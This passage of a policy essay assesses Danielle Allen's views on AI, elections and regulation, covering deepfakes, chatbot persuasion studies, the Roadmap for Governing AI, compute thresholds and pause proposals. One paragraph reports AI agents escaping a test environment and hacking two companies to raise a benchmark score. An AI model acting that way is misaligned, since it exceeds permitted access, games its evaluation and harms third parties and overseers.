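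Allen, Persily and the security expert Bruce Schneier revisited their predictions at the end of the year and agreed that most of the fears had not come true, according to the Ash Center's *The Role of AI in the 2024 Elections* (2024). Allen added that AI would become as common as electricity and that its combined effects might still change politics in ways nobody could predict. That may well be right, but it is much harder to test than what she said in May.

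### False content

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined the fears about false content in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reviewed all 78 cases of AI use in the 2024 elections that the magazine WIRED had collected from around the world, and in 39 they found no intent to deceive. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his voice to talk to voters. They estimated that a video editor or an actor could have made each of the deceptive items without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. The News Literacy Project, which tracked false claims about the American election, found "cheap fakes" made without AI seven times as often as AI content.

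In the best-known American case, a call in January 2024 used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. Its maker spent 20 minutes and $1 on the audio, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, and the consultant behind the call faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive either of two major false stories from the campaign's last weeks, one about immigrants eating pets and the other about the government's hurricane relief.

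Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this to demand. People look for claims that suit what they already believe, and they don't need a convincing video to accept them, so additional false material mostly competes for the same partisan audience. This bears directly on Allen's warning about fact-checkers, which concerns the volume of false material. AI makes such material easier to produce, but getting people to see it and believe it is as hard as before.

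Journalists collected the study's cases, so most fake text and any deepfake that fooled everyone would be missing. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund has 133 entries. The 2024 elections may be a poor guide to later ones because the tools keep improving.

Caution may partly explain why so much of the AI content was not deceptive. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that political consultants and other creators tended to make their use of AI obvious or promotional, to limit legal and reputational risk. But the legal pressure is mild. Most state laws on political deepfakes require only disclosure, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told the magazine that lawmakers trying to keep up would be "addressing yesterday's problems". If she is right, Allen's warning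 could still come true in a later election.

### Persuasion

A chatbot can also change minds by arguing, with or without lies, and the evidence of AI's power to do this is much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. Compared with that group, the AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points, ordinary online workers by 4.7, and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved it by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and doing about eight hours of paid research.

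The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since received coaching. In another of the experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

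Other experiments found similar effects. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Voters are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies, because they have usually made up their minds about candidates. But in a study reported in Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?*, Trump supporters who talked for about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump.

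But these participants had agreed to discuss politics, whereas a real campaign first has to get people's attention. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites an analysis of 40 field experiments that put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choices in general elections at zero. So a chatbot may be more persuasive than a campaign advertisement and still have little effect on votes. The experiments show that AI can persuade people who engage with it, but nobody has yet shown that it has swung an election.

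In an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people, Hackenburg and other colleagues checked almost half a million claims by chatbots. The arguments with the most information were the most persuasive but tended to be less accurate, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*. This supports Allen's worry about misinformation, though she did not predict that the falsehoods would be contained in long, helpful-sounding answers.

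The results are even more relevant to Allen's worry about company power. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that, in the same study, each tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 percentage points of persuasion. This favours the firms with the most chips, but extra training for persuasion made some models up to 51 percent more convincing, so a smaller group with a specially trained model could catch up. A company whose chatbot answers political questions for millions of people has no trouble getting their attention. After the 2024 elections, *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (Jackson and Woolley, 2025) urged researchers to turn to longer-term risks, including a concentration of wealth and power that would preserve "only the façade of democracy". Allen and Weyl had named that danger alongside misinformation before the elections.

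### Distrust

AI could also damage elections by making people doubt everything, and this is the hardest effect to measure. At the end of 2024, Persily noted that several politicians had dismissed unflattering but true events as AI-generated, a tactic whose benefit to them researchers call the liar's dividend. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the danger is real, but the reassuring figures in their study do not cover it.

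Simon and Altay cite an eight-country survey in which 84 percent of people were worried about AI being used to create fake content. They suspect that alarm about AI may lower trust in democracy, a point Persily made in May. We can't tell from surveys of worry how much of the distrust comes from deepfakes and how much from warnings about them, including Allen's.

Her third protection, digital competence, is a better response than blanket suspicion because it aims to improve people's judgement. It has some experimental support in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). In the interview with Gultasli, Allen predicts that people who have used the tools will "inoculate" themselves against manipulation and come to rely mainly on people they know. Nobody could then easily spread a trusted message at scale, so the world that communications technology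 had made small would become big again.

In her first column on social media, Allen blamed Facebook for a loss of distance. If this prediction came true, some of that distance would return, though she does not connect the two. Extremists would find it harder to build a national following if strangers no longer believed them. But honest representatives would also find it harder to reach their voters, and trusted friends can spread a rumour as well as any platform.

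### The resignation

Allen resigned as a contributing columnist on 25 October 2024, after the Post's owner, Jeff Bezos, decided the paper would no longer endorse presidential candidates. She left over misinformation, not AI. In her resignation letter, Allen (2024) recalls that she began writing for the Post during the 2007–08 presidential campaign, when she traced the sources of the rumour that Barack Obama was a Muslim. She names Donald Trump as one of the main people who kept such rumours going, and writes that she never imagined American society "would prove so weak" against misinformation.

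Allen calls the decision "a shameful capitulation to misinformation". The Post had said it wanted to support readers' ability to make up their own minds. She replies that a good argument never stops readers from doing so, and quotes the end of Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, where the speaker tells the audience to judge for itself. In her view, readers surrounded by false claims need examples of careful reasoning, and a newspaper that stops providing them is like a good teacher who walks out during a teacher shortage.

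A reader could use that comparison to criticise Allen, who also walked out. She answers that she had valued the paper's independence and that the decision had destroyed it. An endorsement may do little against misinformation, since it gives a newspaper's opinion of a candidate. Her own work on the Obama rumour was reporting, which Bezos had not stopped. The letter makes more sense as a defence of public argument, which she wanted institutions to model for citizens. The rumour also supports Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, because it spread widely more than a decade before ChatGPT existed.

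Allen became a contributing writer at The Atlantic and founded The Renovator, according to *Looking for Your Favorite Ex-Post Columnist?*, a list of writers who left the Post's opinion section after the decision. The Renovator is named after the democracy renovation she called for in August 2022.

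## What became of the proposals, 2025 and 2026

The April 2023 column gave only a few lines each to audits, standards, compute governance, better public comment and a pause. *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, which Allen, Hubbard and colleagues released as a preprint in January 2024, turned most of these proposals into a scheme of regulation but left out the pause. The journal *AI and Ethics* published the final version, with 17 recommendations, in 2025. Many of the details built on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

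### What the Roadmap proposes

The authors start by claiming that technology should help people flourish. They believe people flourish only if they can govern themselves, which takes democratic institutions and a productive place in the economy as well as privacy and freedom from discrimination. This application of power-sharing liberalism to AI leads them to complain that Biden's order overlooked harms to democracy.

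They also want regulators to look beyond the software. A program that advises judges on bail may have learned racial bias from its training data, which they call a capability risk. Judges may also come to rely on the program and hand over more decisions to it, which can weaken the courts' legitimacy even if the program is accurate. The authors call this an interaction risk, and an auditor who examined only the program would miss it.

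Specialists in AI policy have long argued over whether to focus on present harms, such as bias, or on possible catastrophes. Allen and her co-authors think a government can address both by dividing the work. Existing agencies, with more technical staff, would enforce consumer, labour and civil rights law against AI products. A new AI regulator would coordinate them and watch for new capabilities. This is sensible, although whoever sets the agencies' budgets will still have to decide which to prioritise.

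The new body would license laboratories whose research is likely to produce models with new capabilities. Biden's order had gone less far, requiring companies with enough computing power to register with the Commerce Department. A licensed laboratory would have to evaluate its models during training, before release and afterwards, and keep them secure. It would also have to meet "gating criteria" before releasing a model with new capabilities. The Departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security could run their own tests. On a Harvard Kennedy School podcast in 2025, Allen compared this to the licensing of the national laboratories and said the companies should report closely on what they discover.

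The plan depends on public money. The authors want the Department of Energy to buy computing power that is independent of the private sector, and the government to fund research into uses of AI that companies may neglect, such as tools that help readers put doubtful claims in context. They call for "a significant investment of public funds" but do not name a sum. Schneier has argued for a public agency that provides AI itself, and suggested one on the scale of NIST, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion in 2023.

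On the podcast, Allen also urged governors to set up "GOAT" offices, short for "greatest of all time", as a counterpart to DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency that Elon Musk led in Washington. The offices would use AI to make state governments more open and accountable, but would not regulate AI companies.

### Audits and standards

The auditors in Allen's column would still have needed the companies' consent or a law to see inside a model. The Roadmap's licences would give auditors that access. Outside auditors would check the laboratories' own evaluations, with stricter standards for riskier systems. For low-risk products, NIST might help set up a certification board supported by the industry, and developers would apply for certificates because they help sales. Because companies would place themselves in the low-risk category, the regulator would routinely audit the board's list.

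According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of three leading laboratories have since come to want outsiders to examine frontier models, the most capable ones, before public release: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI. They disagree about who should make the final decision. Amodei wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release. Hassabis prefers a standards body, funded by the industry and overseen by the government, that would begin with voluntary reviews. Altman proposes an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Roadmap had also suggested an "IAEA for AI", but for the narrower purpose of stopping states from using AI weapons against each other's civilians and infrastructure.

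California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but these require less than any of the proposals. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, none of which amounts to a licence. Much also depends on how officials apply the laws, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

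Congress has passed no comparable law. OpenAI's blueprint for one, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would require developers to submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on the blueprint, points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute also doubts that the country needs a new industry of private assessors for only about five frontier laboratories, because government staff might do the work faster and more independently. That is a good objection to Allen's request for third-party auditing, at least for the largest models.

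Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposes federal assurance of frontier models, and says that without it safety depends on "developer-made promises". It also proposes that companies report every quarter on how far they have automated their own AI research. This resembles the reporting Allen asked for on the podcast, but the reports would be confidential, so only officials, not citizens, would learn more about the laboratories.

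### Compute thresholds

The Roadmap drops the column's mistaken definition of compute governance as the regulation of energy. It supports reporting rules based on computing power and asks for public employees able to track who is accumulating that power. The federal reporting rule ended when Trump revoked Biden's order. California's law uses a similar test, defining a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train.

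A fixed number of this kind soon goes out of date. Suppose that a model needs 10^26 operations to become good at finding flaws in banks' software. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. The computing power needed for the same skill then falls as follows:

- At the start: 10^26 operations.
- After one year: 10^26 ÷ 6, or about 1.7 × 10^25.
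- After two years: 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24.

The later models would be just as good at breaking into banks, but a law with a threshold of 10^26 would not cover them. To keep covering such models, the regulator would have to divide the threshold by six every year. The rule would then apply to more and more small developers, and many of their models would be harmless.

A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that such thresholds may quickly become obsolete. It notes that a system's abilities also depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, and that regulators may struggle to update the criteria. The Roadmap's test for a licence, whether a laboratory's research is likely to produce new capabilities, avoids this problem. But the test relies on a forecast, and the laboratory, which is usually best informed to make it, has a reason to understate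 what its research will produce.

Computing power still matters because a company usually needs many chips to discover the methods that later make training cheap. Regulators could therefore use a company's total computing power to decide whether it must report, and then test the models to decide what restrictions each one needs.

### Public comment

The Roadmap recommends building tools like Polis and vTaiwan into government. On the podcast, Allen said she prefers them to opinion polls because people can answer in their own words instead of choosing from a short menu, and have to respond to a few other people's comments before adding their own. The Roadmap also suggests that the companies try something similar, by putting members of the public on their boards or having citizens' assemblies help with decisions.

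California has made the most progress. Engaged California is the country's first state-run deliberation programme, according to the Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality: A Roadmap for Governing AI*, and a new state law is meant to make it last. The programme could become a model for the comment process Allen wanted, though as a state programme it gives citizens no say over federal AI policy.

In Washington, Allen's research network has used the traditional process. The Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality Comments to White House OSTP on National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* describes a series of memos the network sent to the Biden White House, and the Roadmap reuses parts of them. The network later commented on the Trump administration's plans too, as Hubbard and Stanger report in *GETTING-Plurality Comments on White House OSTP AI Action Plan*. Experts at Harvard can always take part in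 this way, but the column was about participation by everyone else.

### From a pause to pacing

In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic said the world should have the option "to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, because society and safety research might not keep up, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). That is close to Allen's reason for signing the pause letter. But according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), Anthropic also worried that AI systems would soon improve themselves without human oversight, a possibility Allen's column had not relied on.

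OpenAI did briefly pause its model training. In July it revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A laboratory can therefore halt when it sees a reason to, but OpenAI's own leaders made that decision, and the 2023 letter had said that such decisions should not be left to them.

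A week later, staff of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatories, and they included senior executives, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation, including outside testing and evaluators who would work inside the laboratories. The three proposals differ a good deal:

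| | Pause letter, March 2023 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Amodei, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The laboratories, or governments if the laboratories cannot agree quickly | Left open, but the US government would support international work on the tools | The government, which could block risky training |
| What triggers a delay | Any training run for a system more powerful than GPT-4 | Nothing yet | A finding that training is too risky, or a much stronger model that is ready to help build the next one |
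| How long it lasts | At least six months | No period given | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before the stronger model can help |

Amodei's trigger is better than the letter's because it depends on what a new model can do, so it would still make sense after GPT-4 was out of date. It also puts an elected government in charge. But Allen wanted a pause so that the public and its institutions could learn about AI and decide how to govern it. Sixty to ninety days may be enough for experts to test a model, but Congress could hardly write a law in that time. Amodei opposes a general pause, so his plan would not provide more time.

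His proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. In September, the lead lawmakers behind the three state laws tried another route. In a letter published through the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged the laboratories to agree among themselves on a framework for pacing. They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. It may well be faster than legislation, but it is odd for elected lawmakers to ask the companies to settle the matter. An agreement in which the public had no part could not satisfy a philosopher of power-sharing such as Allen.

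### Objections to licensing

The Roadmap has no section on objections, but its proposals partly answer the main ones. Licensing might slow innovation, and the Trump administration has publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI" for fear of falling behind China. Allen and her co-authors would leave low-risk products to industry certification and spend public money on research, and they say they do not want the public sector to take over markets. This helps most developers, but a frontier laboratory would still have to wait for approval. The authors would probably accept that delay, since they write that consumer demand alone cannot justify high-risk technology.

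The government has delayed models even without a licensing system. Axios reports that fears about cyberattacks led officials to intervene twice in the summer of 2026, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios calls this "improvised regulation". A company might prefer published criteria that it could prepare for.

Other critics object to government involvement more broadly. CEI's *Misalignment by design* rejects central planning as a way to meet AI's demand for computing power and electricity, and argues for privatisation and new forms of ownership. It criticises public AI infrastructure in general and is not aimed at Allen, who proposes public computers mainly for testing and research.

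Allen should worry more about regulatory capture, in which the biggest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and technical staff to get through a complicated approval process, as Axios notes, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which is not about Allen either, warns against creating a regulatory apparatus that could concentrate power in a few firms. Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer who appeared on the podcast with Allen, recalled that the first American regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, was set up to protect the railroad industry.

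The Roadmap's answer is to use anti-monopoly law against the companies and to reform elections so that they have less hold over lawmakers. Those are reasonable remedies, but they would take years, and the companies could shape the licensing rules in the meantime. The authors also oppose the "unregulated release" of open-source models. That may be wise on security grounds, but it would restrict a source of competition for the large laboratories. (Microsoft was among the funders of the research network that produced the paper.)

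The hardest objection is that the government may not be able to do the job. The Roadmap recommends that the government hire more engineers and people trained in ethics, and that universities expect their technical graduates to do some national service. But the federal government was cutting its workforce when Allen recorded the podcast in 2025. An understaffed licensing body would either hold up every new model or approve models it had not properly examined. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that CAISI's evaluations would restrain developers only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

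### Allen's position now

Allen has since partly conceded this last objection. In a 2026 interview with Gultasli for the European Center for Populism Studies, she says that the United States currently lacks the capacity to regulate AI. She considers this a political problem, not a permanent one, because Europe has shown that democracies can regulate AI. In the column she had asked for new AI measures while democracy was being repaired, but now she puts the repair first.

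Her view of who threatens democracy has also sharpened. In 2023 she and Musk signed the same letter. In a 2025 talk in Paris, which the Ash Center's *A Time for Choosing* summarises, she described his DOGE as the work of people who think a talented few should hold unchecked power. She contrasted this with what she calls synthetic technocracy, in which companies keep control of the technology and the state compensates those who lose their jobs. She identifies that view with effective altruism, a label many effective altruists would dispute. She prefers plurality, the alternative from her 2021 paper. Even so, on the podcast she credited DOGE with arguing that government needs modernising.

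Allen also tells Gultasli that the country needs a bill of rights against the powers of AI, which would spell out how existing protections, such as the one against warrantless searches, apply when AI makes surveillance easy. Her August 2022 column proposed no regulation of Facebook, but she now wants the law to treat a platform's algorithm more like an editor. She considers it a mistake that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

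Allen may be too pessimistic about what can be done before the larger reforms. Three states passed AI laws without them, and the federal government intervened in the release of frontier models. She could reply that the state laws mainly require disclosure, and that the people hold little power under a government that improvises in private.

Asked what would help most, Allen says that changes should strengthen human judgement, but that she cannot list specific ones. She thinks assessments of new models should include this as a criterion, and admits that it is hard to tell whether a technology meets it. Testing whether a model can write malware is much easier than finding out whether its users have become better at judging for themselves.
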